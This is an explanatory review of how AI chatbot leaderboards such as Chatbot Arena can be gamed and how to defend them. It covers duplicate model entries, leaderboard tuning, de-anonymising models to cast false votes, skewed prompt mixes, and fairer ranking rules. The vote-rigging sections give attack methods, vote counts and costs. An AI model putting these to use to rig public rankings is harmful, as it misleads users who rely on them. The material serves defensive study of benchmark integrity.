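The researchers used simulated votes to test how much submitting copies of a model could raise its rank. They treated Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the true scores and matched the average number of votes per pair on each real leaderboard. They then added one to five copies of each model in turn and recorded the rank of its best copy. Adding a single copy raised some models by seven or more places. The largest gains were on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. Gains on the main text leaderboard were much smaller.

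Models in the middle of the list benefited most, because many others had similar scores. The best models gained little, because scores near the top are further apart and a model that never falls below third place can rise by at most two places. These simulations show that copying can greatly improve the rank of a mid-list model, but not that it would often change which model ranks first.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

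Hays and colleagues propose a rule that makes copies unprofitable without having to identify them. It has four steps:

1. Each developer ranks its own entries before the voting.
2. The platform collects votes and fits Bradley-Terry as usual.
3. For each entry, the platform looks at its fitted score and the scores of all entries that the same developer ranked above it. The lowest of these becomes the entry's corrected score.
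4. The platform ranks all models by corrected score, using each developer's own order to break ties among its entries.

Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model with a true score of 1,500 and names one of them as its first choice. By chance, one copy scores 1,508 and the other 1,492. The table shows the developer's best score under three rules:

| | First choice lucky | Second choice lucky | Average |
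|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1,508 | 1,508 | 1,508 |
| Average the two if they contradict the developer's order | 1,508 | 1,500 | 1,504 |
| You-Rank-We-Rank | 1,508 | 1,492 | 1,500 |

If the second choice gets the lucky score, You-Rank-We-Rank lowers it to 1,492. The developer's best score is always that of its first choice, so submitting a copy doesn't give the developer a second chance at a high score. The averaging rule would remove only half the advantage here. It resembles a method that ICML, a machine-learning conference, used to combine reviewers' scores with authors' rankings of their own papers.

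The guarantee is approximate, because a copy still competes with the other models. With enough models and votes, a developer can gain only negligibly from any strategy other than entering each distinct model once. This holds even if the developer ranks its own models incorrectly.

If the developers' rankings are right, the correction also can't increase the largest error in any model's score. In the simulations, the final order was closer to the true order than under plain Bradley-Terry, often with dozens fewer wrongly ordered pairs. It usually stayed closer when developers made mistakes, unless their rankings contained about as many wrongly ordered pairs as there were models on the list. Submitting copies brought almost no gain on average, although a few models still rose by up to about two places.

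The correction puts developers with several good models at a disadvantage, because it can lower a score but never raise it. If six equally good models had errors as small as Argon's, the one its developer ranked last would score about 3 points too low on average. At the top of Arena's text table, that is enough to drop it several places.

### When developers misreport or keep adding models

Developers may also have a reason to misreport the order of their models. Suppose a company has a closed model with a true score of 1,480 and an open-weight model with a true score of 1,475. Neither can lead the overall table, but the open-weight model might lead its own category. Based on the votes, the closed model scores 1,465 and the open-weight model 1,476. If the company truthfully ranked the closed model first, the open-weight model's score falls to 1,465, but if it ranked the open-weight model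 first, that model keeps its score of 1,476.

Misreporting can make the ranking permanently wrong. If a developer places a much better model below a weak one, the better model keeps the weak one's score no matter how many votes arrive. A developer might also do this by mistake. Hays and colleagues suggest that developers could learn the right order through private testing, as long as the platform collects new votes for the public ranking.

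The rule also has two variants. One applies the correction only when two models' confidence intervals overlap. Once there are enough votes to separate the models, the developer's order no longer matters, so the ranking becomes correct even if the developer was wrong. This variant protects slightly less well against copies, because confidence intervals sometimes miss the true score.

The other variant applies the correction separately within each leaderboard. In the example, the closed model could no longer lower the open-weight model's score in the open-weight table. With this variant, a developer that enters each model once never gains by misreporting, even with few votes. But two models could appear in opposite orders in the main table and a category table, which would confuse readers.

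A harder problem is that developers on a live leaderboard release models one after another. A developer could submit a copy of a model, see its score, then submit another copy ranked above the first, and repeat this until one scored well by chance. Hays and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Requiring new entries to go below old ones would prevent this, but it would also keep a better version from scoring above its predecessor. A platform that introduced self-ranking would still need to limit or review frequent replacements.

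### Tuning a model to the leaderboard

Developers can also train a model to do well on the kind of task the leaderboard uses. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data from Arena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts with an AI model as judge. Their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement didn't extend to general knowledge.

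LMArena fairly objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the experiment can't show how far Arena scores would rise. But it does show that conversations from Arena can help with prompts of the same kind, which makes unequal access to those conversations important.

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, modelled why developers keep tuning their models. Each model has an underlying ability, and its developer can pay for extra training that raises the model's score on one benchmark. Higher ranks bring larger rewards. An outcome is stable if no developer gains by changing only its own effort. Under the paper's assumptions, if a stable outcome exists, it ranks the models by ability and no developer pays for extra training.

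Such an outcome often doesn't exist. Suppose first place is worth 10 more than second, and the weaker of two developers can overtake the stronger by spending 4. If neither spends anything, the weaker one gains by overtaking. The stronger one can respond by training until overtaking it again would cost more than 10. The weaker developer then stops spending, so the stronger one no longer needs the extra training. Once it stops too, the weaker one can overtake again for 4.

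Chen and colleagues study a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator gives every model the same extra training on the task before scoring it. Further training then brings smaller improvements, so a developer needs much more of it to overtake a higher-ranked model. They tried this with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns. Without the common training, 18 extra steps were enough to change the order, but after 3,000 common steps a developer would need at least 384,668 more. The larger figure is extrapolated from fitted curves far beyond ordinary training, so it is better evidence of a large increase in the training required than of the exact amount.

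Arena can't easily use this remedy because it has no fixed task to train on, and companies with closed models would have to let an outsider train them. The theory still helps explain which leaderboards developers tune for most. Developers are most tempted to tune their models to overtake a rival when scores are close and moving up one place brings a large reward, and the scores of Arena's leading models are very close.

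A shared leaderboard may also reduce the variety of models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), which studies this effect, cites work by Donahue and Raghavan showing that ranking by plain win rate can make competing models more alike, while some weighted win rates encourage developers to specialise. Rules about the number of entries wouldn't change these incentives.

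### Choosing rules for a leaderboard

A cap on private variants limits how much a developer can gain by picking the one with the highest score. With 3,000 votes each, the top score among 27 equally good models would be about 15 points too high, compared with about 6.5 among three. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing at most three variants at a time. But a developer could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three, so the cap should apply to the total tested for each released model, not the number tested at once.

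Disclosure lets readers judge the scores. Singh and colleagues want every private variant's score made public, with no option to withdraw it. Companies may resist this because it reveals how unfinished products performed. A platform could instead publish how many variants a developer tested before each release and how many votes each received. Outsiders could then estimate how much testing several variants could have inflated the released model's score, without learning much about the unreleased models. These counts should include withdrawn tests, since a developer can stop testing a variant that starts badly.

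Scoring released models on fresh votes alone is the most direct remedy for private selection. Developers could still use Arena to find their best variant, which LMArena considers one of its benefits, but lucky test results wouldn't count toward its score. Scores would be delayed, or have wider error margins in the first weeks. Fresh votes don't solve the problem of public copies, because each copy collects its own fresh votes.

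Ranking models as tied when their scores are close reduces the reward for a few lucky points. Arena publishes a rank spread for each model but sorts its table by a unique raw rank, so developers can still advertise a first place that rests on a gap smaller than the error margin. Fixed tiers would reduce the reward for small gains within a tier but increase it for crossing the border into a higher one. Chen and colleagues' model predicts the most tuning around such a border. Overlapping rank spreads avoid a single border, as long as the platform calculates them from votes cast after selection.

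Self-ranking is the only one of these measures designed for public copies, but Hays and colleagues have tested it only in simulations. The version that ignores a developer's order once the votes are clear is the safest to try. Arena's coding and expert leaderboards would be good places to start, because a single copy can gain many ranks there. On the main text leaderboard, scoring new models on fresh votes and publishing the number of variants tested would probably help more than self-ranking, with less risk of holding back a better model.

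## Protecting the ranking from manipulated votes and skewed prompts

Rules for developers don't stop anyone from voting dishonestly. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but a determined voter may recognise a model from its answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained simple software to identify a chosen model's answers, with more than 95% accuracy for most of the models they tested. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, co-wrote the paper, and the team reported the weakness to Arena in August 2024, before publication.

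### Why a vote between two models can move a third

Suppose A and B split 100 votes evenly, and each beats C in 75 votes out of 100. Bradley-Terry gives A and B the same score. Someone then adds ten votes for C over B. B's score falls because it has lost ten contests it should mostly have won. A now leads B by about 17 points, even though none of the added votes involved A. Ten votes for A over B would have produced a lead of about 24 points, so the indirect votes are nearly three quarters as effective.

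C's score also rises, which helps A a little because A usually beats C. On a large leaderboard, these effects spread through shared opponents. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives an informal proof that a vote between any two models can affect the position of a third.

The ten votes would not affect a rule that uses each pair's majority separately, because B still beats C, by 75 to 35, and A and B are still tied. Copeland's rule would lower B only if C tied with it, which would take 50 added votes. Votes between B and C can affect A's place under such rules if they reverse a majority or change how the rule resolves a cycle. But if A is the Condorcet winner, no vote between two other models can move it out of first place under a Condorcet-consistent rule.

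### How many false votes it takes

Min and colleagues used about 1.7 million stored Arena votes on 129 models to simulate two attackers, one who votes only when the target model appears and another who votes on every pair in whatever way helps the target most. The table shows the average gain for six models that started around 92nd place.

| Added votes | Places gained, voting only on the target | Places gained, voting on every pair |
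|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

With 20,000 votes on every pair, the target still rose about five places when it appeared in none of them. Another 100,000 votes from ordinary users hardly reduced the gains. Recognising the models mattered more, as the gain fell from about ten places to between four and six when the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the battles.

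According to the paper's summary, "only hundreds of new votes" can improve a model's rank. That is plausible in the crowded middle of the list, where 5,000 votes raised a model five places, but leading models are harder to raise. In a test on 22 other models, including several near the top, the average gain was only about two places, and GPT-4o mini stayed fourth.

Huang and colleagues report that an attack needs far fewer votes than Min and colleagues do, mostly because they count only the votes the attacker cast after spotting the target, while Min and colleagues count every battle. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, moving the second-place model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth to first took 3,127. The last of 129 models needed 381 to rise four places. A given model appears in about one battle in 65, so the 696 votes required about 45,000 requests.

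Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 votes to their set of about 100,000. Choosing the result that most helped the target model for each pair raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models rose by more than ten. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. A method that needed less computation because it didn't recalculate the scores after each vote raised models by at most 15 places, but it lifted 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the first method. As with added copies, models gained most when many others had slightly higher scores.

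When the researchers varied the size of the dataset, adding about 10% more votes gave roughly the same gains each time, so the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the dataset. For Arena's text leaderboard, 10% would be more than 900,000 votes, though this extrapolates to a leaderboard about 90 times the size of the original data.

The total is also a poor guide to how secure a new model's place is. If its contests are close and its opponents' scores are well known, each extra loss costs a model about 347 points divided by its number of votes. Gemini 4 Carbon, with 4,262 votes, would lose its seven-point lead after about 86 false losses. The same drop would take about 1,700 for Claude Opus 4.6, which has 84,188 votes. (Arena's weights would change these figures somewhat.)

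All these attacks were simulated on stored votes. Fleisig and colleagues also assumed in their main results that the attacker could identify the models. In the closest thing to a live test, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, 2024) got 100 automated votes past Arena's bot checks in October 2024, but made every one a tie to avoid distorting the ranking. This showed that false votes could get in, but not that enough would survive later filtering to change a model's rank.

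Arena stated in Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that there were none, since an attacker would try to look like an ordinary user.

### What defences add to the cost

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

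where $N$ is the number of requests or votes, $m$ is the most that one account can make, and the last term is the cost of software that recognises the target. If a leaderboard had no defences, one account would be enough and each action would cost almost nothing. The whole attack would then cost about $440, nearly all of it for the software. Arena already had bot detection and limits on use, so $440 was never a realistic price there.

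A limit of 100 requests per account would force an attacker who needs 45,000 requests to use 450 accounts. Requiring a login tied to an email address or phone number makes each account more expensive, but it may put off some honest users or change what they ask. Request limits also affect enthusiasts. Huang and colleagues mention the median user's activity as a possible limit, but that would restrict about half of honest users, so a higher limit would be more reasonable.

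A CAPTCHA, a test to block bots, adds a small cost to every vote but also slows down honest voters. Rejecting repeated prompts could cost attackers far more, because Huang and colleagues estimate that preparing the software for each new prompt costs $2.20. At that price, 45,000 requests with different prompts would cost about $99,000. But Min and colleagues found that their software also worked on prompts it hadn't been trained on, so the real cost is probably much lower. Rejecting repeats would also discard some prompts that reflect real demand.

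### Checking accounts and votes

A platform can also look for accounts with unusual voting patterns. Huang and colleagues' test calculates how likely an account's choices would be if it voted like the general population, and flags the account if that probability is below 1%. The test catches an attacker who votes at random on pairs that don't include the target model, but misses one who copies the public ranking on those pairs.

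To catch the second kind of attacker, the platform could publish slightly altered scores and look for accounts whose votes follow them. Larger alterations catch more attackers but misplace more models, which would be a serious problem at the top of Arena's table, where many models have similar scores.

A 1% threshold would also flag about one honest account in 100. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a stricter test on a leaderboard for AI models that generate 3D objects. Users must log in, and the platform flags an account only if its voting pattern would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Those 31 accounts almost certainly voted differently from other users, but some of their owners may just have unusual tastes.

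Honest voters often disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions on criteria such as reasoning and writing style. The students had clear instructions and unlimited time, but their agreement was often close to chance. A platform that removes every unusual voter would therefore make its users look more united than they are. It is safer to review flagged accounts and compare the rankings with and without their votes.

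Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for accounts whose votes keep helping the same model. They would also prevent users from viewing many pairs without voting, because attackers can otherwise wait for the pairs they want, but honest users who can't decide may then vote carelessly. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, replacing 10% of about 55,000 votes with random choices moved two of three models by five places. Random votes spread evenly over all pairs would shrink the gaps between scores but, on average, leave the order unchanged, so chance probably explains much of this movement.

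Filtering individual votes doesn't require identifying accounts, but it distorts honest results more. Min and colleagues tried discarding any new vote against a model that had a predicted win rate above 70%. With this filter, 20,000 false votes raised a model six or seven places instead of about ten. But if a model honestly wins 75% of its votes against a rival, the filter would discard every new loss, and the model would appear to win all the new votes.

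### Honest votes on skewed prompts

Someone can also raise a model's rank without casting false votes, by choosing prompts that the model handles well. To test this, Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of stored battles in that language. Models rose by up to 15 places. Reka Core went from 33rd to 18th with Hungarian battles, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. Some models moved with as few as 500 extra battles.

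Looking for unusual languages won't catch every such attempt. When the researchers also grouped prompts by whether they involved complexity, creativity, specialist knowledge or mathematics, models still rose by up to 14 places. Combining skewed languages with copies of other models produced gains of up to 45 places.

These gains are probably overstated. A language needed only 20 battles to be included, which is less than one per model on average across the 55 models. A model could rank highly in a language through luck, and copying the battles would multiply the effect of that luck. The researchers also found that models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer battles, which fits this explanation. Real users writing new Hungarian prompts would get new results, which might not favour the same model.

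The mix of prompts can become skewed without bad intentions, for example if the site becomes popular in one country, and this could change the ranking. An operator can look for both deliberate and unintentional skew by fitting a separate ranking for each group of prompts and tracking each group's share of the votes over time. Arena's data already include each vote's time, language and type of task, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes. The main drawback is lower precision, since a model with 100 votes in a language has a margin of error of about 68 points either way.

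Fleisig and colleagues propose giving each group of prompts equal weight, so that a flood of prompts from one group can't dominate the result. Suppose a leaderboard has 99,000 votes on English prompts and 1,000 on Hungarian ones, and someone adds 10,000 Hungarian votes. Without weights, the Hungarian share of the vote rises from 1% to 10%. With equal weights, it stays at 50%.

This weighting would make each Hungarian vote count 99 times as much as an English one, so a few false Hungarian votes could badly distort the ranking. The scores would also be much less precise, because 100,000 votes would provide about as much information as 4,000 evenly weighted ones.

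If a ranking is meant to reflect ordinary use, fixing each group's weight at its usual share would be better. Hungarian would then keep 1% of the weight during the flood. Someone would have to decide how to divide prompts into groups and update the weights when demand really changed. Fleisig and colleagues also outline a method that uses the similarity between prompts and answers instead of fixed groups, but they haven't tested it.

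### Votes whose removal changes the leader

An operator can also measure how few votes could change the order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, the study in which removing two votes changed the leader, estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. It removes the votes that support the gap most, then refits the scores to check whether the order has changed. To test whether the top five would change, it compares models inside the group with models outside it, starting with the pairs closest in score. The search can miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order, but the refit confirms every change it reports.

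The two votes were GPT-4-1106-preview's losses to Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it moved from second place to first. Surprising results like these have the largest effect on Bradley-Terry scores. The study ran the same check on several platforms:

| Platform | Judge | Removals that change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
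| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The researchers suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. But it also compares only six models, and its top two may have scores that are further apart. The study found that the result depends heavily on this gap, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of better judges. Percentages can also mislead on small datasets. In a set of 278 tennis matches, changing the leader took 2.2% of the results, or six matches.

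This check measures how easily removing votes changes the ranking. It doesn't detect fraud, because it uses the full results to pick the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, and those votes may be honest. Fraud can even make a ranking look more stable. If someone adds thousands of false votes for the leader, its lead grows, and changing the order then requires removing more votes.

To look for fraud, a platform could instead remove all the votes from one account or one day at a time and refit the scores. Only someone with the account records can remove votes by account. The original check takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

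*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) also tested adding votes and reversing existing ones. On the same Arena data, its method changed the leader by removing five votes or reversing three. On WebDev Arena, it needed 179 removals, compared with 18 in the earlier study. Both searches are approximate, and the studies may have treated ties differently, so neither count is a reliable minimum. Changing as many as 30 votes at random barely affected the order of the Arena models.

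The same study gives a reason to publish close models as tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues counted how many changes it took to swap two neighbouring models in the ranking, and how many it took to swap them so clearly that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. The clear swap took 13 times as many changes on average. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place in the Arena data, it took 19 removals instead of 2.

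Nineteen votes is still very few, and ties don't protect a model's sole first place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* found leaderboards where a model lost sole first place when a small share of votes was removed, even when the ranking used confidence intervals. Publishing ties requires no extra votes or computation, but it makes the order less definite.

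## Reporting results when groups of users disagree

Even if every vote is honest and the mix of prompts is right, a single ranking can serve a large group of users badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* illustrates this with six models and two populations. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The second population has ten groups of equal size:

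| Groups 1 to 5 | Groups 6 to 10 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, F, D, E | A, D, E, F, C, B |
| C, B, D, F, E, A | A, D, E, F, B, C |
| C, D, A, F, B, E | B, C, E, F, A, D |
| A, E, B, F, D, C | B, C, E, F, D, A |
| B, E, D, F, A, C | A, C, D, F, E, B |

Both populations produce the same pairwise votes. In all 15 pairs, 60% of users prefer the model that comes earlier in the alphabet, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models from A to F both times.

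If each user tries the top three models, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, because 50% rank A first, 30% B and 20% C. In the first population, 40% of users find only their three least favourite models, while their favourite, F, is at the bottom of the leaderboard.

No rule that uses only pooled pairwise votes can tell these populations apart. This includes Bradley-Terry, Kemeny, ranked pairs, Schulze and maximal lotteries, and more votes of the same kind don't help. The platform needs to know which votes came from the same person. If it asks each user to compare both A and E with F, it will find that 60% of the first population prefer both to F, but only 30% of the second do. Labels such as language or task can also help if they match the groups that disagree. Arena's public data include these labels but don't identify voters.

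### Local stability

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* uses a condition from the theory of electing committees. A set $W$ of $k$ models is locally stable if, for every model $x$ outside it, at most $1/k$ of users prefer $x$ to everything in the set:

$$\Pr[x \succ \text{every model in } W] \leq \frac{1}{k}$$

The idea is that a group large enough to deserve one of the $k$ places shouldn't have to do without a model it prefers to all of them. A whole ranking is locally stable if its top one, top two, top three and so on all are. In the first population, the order from A to F fails from the top three onwards:

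| Models listed | Users who prefer F to all of them | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 40% | 50% |
| Top 3 | 40% | 33% |
| Top 4 | 40% | 25% |
| Top 5 | 40% | 20% |

Moving F up to second place fixes this, because everyone then has their favourite in the top two.

Exact stability isn't always possible. Suppose half of users rank models A, B, C and D above all others and divide evenly among the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. The other half do the same with E, F, G and H. Any set of three models includes at most one from A to D or at most one from E to H. If, say, A is the only model from the first group in the set, three quarters of that half prefer D to everything in the set. They make up 37.5% of all users, above the 33% limit.

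### Choosing the set

The paper therefore aims for approximate stability. Its algorithm fills the $k$ places in rounds, with about half of them in the first round, a quarter in the second and so on:

1. Compute a lottery over groups of models of the size needed for this round, such that local stability approximately holds on average over the draws.
2. From the groups in the lottery, pick the one that satisfies the most users. A user is satisfied if their favourite in that group is at least as good, in their view, as their favourite in about a quarter of the groups the lottery might draw.
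3. Set the satisfied users aside and repeat with the others.

Each round satisfies at least about three quarters of the remaining users, but the number of places only halves, so later rounds have more places per remaining user. For any model that the algorithm leaves out, ignoring sampling error, at most $8/k$ of users are satisfied in the first round and still prefer that model to the whole final set. The limit is $4/k$ for the second round, $2/k$ for the third and so on, which adds up to $16/k$.

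This guarantee is too weak to be useful for short lists. For a top ten, $16/k$ is 160% of users, so it rules nothing out. Even for a set of 100 models, it allows 16% of users to prefer the same outside model.

To get a full ranking, the paper computes sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on models, then lists the new models in each set below the earlier ones. This makes the bound four times as large. A simpler version adds one model at a time, choosing each for the users who are still unsatisfied. It has no comparable guarantee but did slightly better in simulations.

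The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to $k$. In one run that chose five models, the algorithm used 18,540 simulated users, with a median of 38 comparisons each and a maximum of 98. A run of the simpler version ranked 20 models with a median of only 5 comparisons per user, but it used 74,150 users.

### What the Arena simulation found

To simulate users, the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking of 20 leading models to each of the 20 largest prompt categories in a public set of Arena votes. Each simulated user's ranking was a random variation on one category's ranking. A parameter, $\phi$, controlled how much users varied, from 0.1 (very little) to 0.9 (a lot).

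The overall Bradley-Terry ranking violated local stability for the top four and top five when $\phi$ was 0.1, and for the top five when $\phi$ was 0.5. When $\phi$ was 0.9, the ranking was stable for every list length because there were no longer large groups with the same favourite. Both new methods were stable for every list length and every value of $\phi$.

The category rankings suggest a reason for the violations. A March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the two largest categories but only sixth in the overall ranking. Together, those categories made up 30% of the simulated users, which exceeds the limits for both a top four and a top five.

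However, these users weren't badly served. One of the two categories ranked the released Gemini 2.5 Pro second, the other ranked a version of ChatGPT-4o second, and these were the top two models overall. Local stability depends on how many users prefer an outside model, but not on how much better they think it is. In one run at $\phi = 0.1$, the simpler version put the released Gemini 2.5 Pro first and its preview second, which adds little variety.

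These results also depend on treating each category's fitted ranking as its users' true preferences, although the order of closely matched models may be due to chance. The algorithm can't be tested on stored votes, because it chooses which pairs to show each user based on their earlier answers. To use it, Arena would have to recognise returning users and assume that their preferences stay the same from one prompt to the next. False accounts would also be a risk, because a locally stable top ten has to include any model that more than 10% of accounts prefer to all others.

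### Robust lotteries

A leaderboard can protect language groups even if its only information about users is the language of each prompt. Khalaf and colleagues do this with robust lotteries, a version of maximal lotteries designed to handle changes in the mix of users.

A small change in that mix can greatly alter a maximal lottery. In the earlier example, English and Spanish speakers disagree only about models 1 and 3, with majorities of 80% to 20% in opposite directions. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, model 1 narrowly beats model 3 and wins outright. At 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, which completes a cycle:

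| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery, 51% English | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery, 49% English | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| Robust lottery, any mix | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

A robust lottery maximises the result in the worst plausible case. If $M_{ij}(w)$ is model $i$'s margin over model $j$ when the groups have weights $w$, the method chooses the probabilities $p_i$ that solve

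$$\max_p \; \min_{w,\,j} \; \sum_i p_i\, M_{ij}(w)$$

where the minimum covers every rival $j$ and every plausible set of weights. In the table, the robust lottery wins at least 40% of votes in either language against any rival. Model 1 alone would win only 20% of Spanish speakers' votes against model 3. Model 2 gets a third of the probability because Spanish speakers prefer it to model 3, even though both groups prefer model 1 to it.

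A setting called $\rho$ limits how far the mix may move from the observed one. At 0, the method gives an ordinary maximal lottery, and at 1 it protects every group regardless of size. Khalaf and colleagues give a formula for a $\rho$ that covers sampling error in the mix. For the 37,109 Arena votes in four languages they studied, the formula gives about 2.5% at 95% confidence. Choosing a much larger $\rho$ means deciding that small groups deserve protection beyond their share of the votes.

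Robust lotteries satisfy weaker forms of some of the axioms that maximal lotteries satisfy. A model that beats every rival under all plausible mixes gets all the probability, but a Condorcet winner in the pooled votes might not. If English speakers cast 75% of the votes in the example, model 1 beats both rivals overall, but the robust lottery gives it only two thirds of the probability. Adding a copy that does no better than the original against any opponent in any group leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged. The axiom for merged groups fails when there are three or more models, because combining two populations can change which case is worst.

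On the Arena votes, the maximal lottery included only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the fully robust lottery also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes not used in the calculation, robust lotteries raised the win rate in the worst-served language and slightly lowered it in the best-served one.

The researchers also looked for pairs of models on which languages disagreed. For the five most disputed pairs, two randomly drawn votes came from languages with opposite majorities 42% to 47% of the time, near the maximum of 50%. However, these figures rest on very few votes. English speakers preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash in 54 votes, while the opposite majorities came from 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese votes. None of the five pairs had more than 30 votes in any language other than English.

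Chance alone would produce many such pairs. If two models were equally good in every language, English would still disagree with all three other languages one time in eight, and the 23 models in the study form 253 pairs. The improvement on held-out votes is better evidence that languages differ.

### Separate rankings by task or prompt

A more familiar solution is to publish a separate ranking for each group. *compar:IA* (2026) describes an arena that the French government runs for French speakers. The arena also uses Bradley-Terry, and *compar:IA* warns that its rankings are indicative, not definitive.

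In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that a separate ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes to be stable. Questions about SQL, a database language, made up 0.6% of Arena's prompts at the time, so a stable SQL ranking would have required up to about a million votes across all topics. At the same share, Arena's present 9.2 million text votes would include about 55,000 on SQL, though spread over many more models. Narrower topics would still have too few votes for a stable ranking.

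Frick and colleagues instead trained a language model to read a prompt and predict a Bradley-Terry score for every AI model on that prompt, using up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models. It predicted new votes better than the ordinary ranking did, and this improvement was several times as large as the ordinary ranking's improvement over guessing. Bakshi and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no improvement from more flexible methods that ignored the prompt. One score per model can therefore summarise the pooled votes well but still predict poorly which models people will prefer for a particular prompt.

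A company can average these predictions over its own prompts to rank models for its own needs. In tests on Chinese and mathematical prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to the one based on votes in the same category.

The predictions can also determine which model answers each request. In January 2025, the researchers entered four versions of such a router on Arena, and all four scored higher than the best single model available to them. The best version led by 25 points overall and by 51 points in a comparison of each entry's weakest category. The 25-point lead is probably an overestimate, since the four versions shared only 8,616 votes and the researchers attributed the best one's unusually high score to chance.

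The method can't distinguish between users who send the same prompt but want different kinds of answer. Its rankings are also harder for outsiders to check than rankings fitted to published votes, and adding a new AI model requires votes and further training.

Readers could also set the weights themselves. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, built a tool that lets users choose types of prompt and how much each counts. About 30% of the 135,634 Arena votes they studied were on prompts about software and AI, so someone who wants help with travel plans has good reason to change the weights. But they divided the prompts into 400 topics, with about 340 votes each on average, so a reader who picks one narrow topic will mostly see noise.

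### Small portfolios of rankings or models

A leaderboard could instead publish a few rankings that together suit most users. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* fitted 389 rankings to groups of Arena votes, mostly defined by language and task, and searched for a small set of rankings. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the winner a high enough probability, such as 65%. At one moderate threshold, five rankings covered more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking.

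That comparison greatly overstates how well the portfolio performs, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings fits it. A ranking with wide gaps between all its scores, together with its exact reverse, would cover every vote even if users chose at random. Some of the 389 rankings may also come from as few as 50 votes on 52 models. With so little data, Bradley-Terry can fit nearly every vote by making the gaps very large. A fair test would choose a ranking for each user before looking at their vote.

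The study also reports that six well-chosen models cover about twice as many votes as the top six in the overall ranking. This too is hard to interpret, because a vote compares only two models and the study has to infer what the voter would think of all the others. The two results also don't seem to use the same measure, since Gemini 2.5 Pro alone covers 16% of votes in one list and 11% in the other.

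A portfolio is still a sound idea if it guarantees something to each type of user. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) requires a small set of policies, or ways for an AI system to behave, that includes a nearly optimal one for every possible weighting of several goals. Unlike local stability, this limits how much any user can lose. But it requires a measure of how well each policy meets each goal, which pairwise votes don't provide.

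### When one overall ranking is enough

The best evidence that groups disagree comes from *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), which collected comparisons of 28 models from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain whose demographics were known. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Some of these differences are noise, but noise should affect the political and ethnic comparisons too, so the larger effect of age is probably real.

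The same study also supports having an overall ranking, since groups can disagree about many places in a ranking and still mostly agree on the first. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 95.6% probability of being the best model overall, and it came first on all four narrower questions, about reasoning, style, flow of conversation and trust. Similarly, in the data behind the Arena simulation, the released Gemini 2.5 Pro or its March preview led 12 of the 20 prompt categories, and those 12 had about 64% of the votes.

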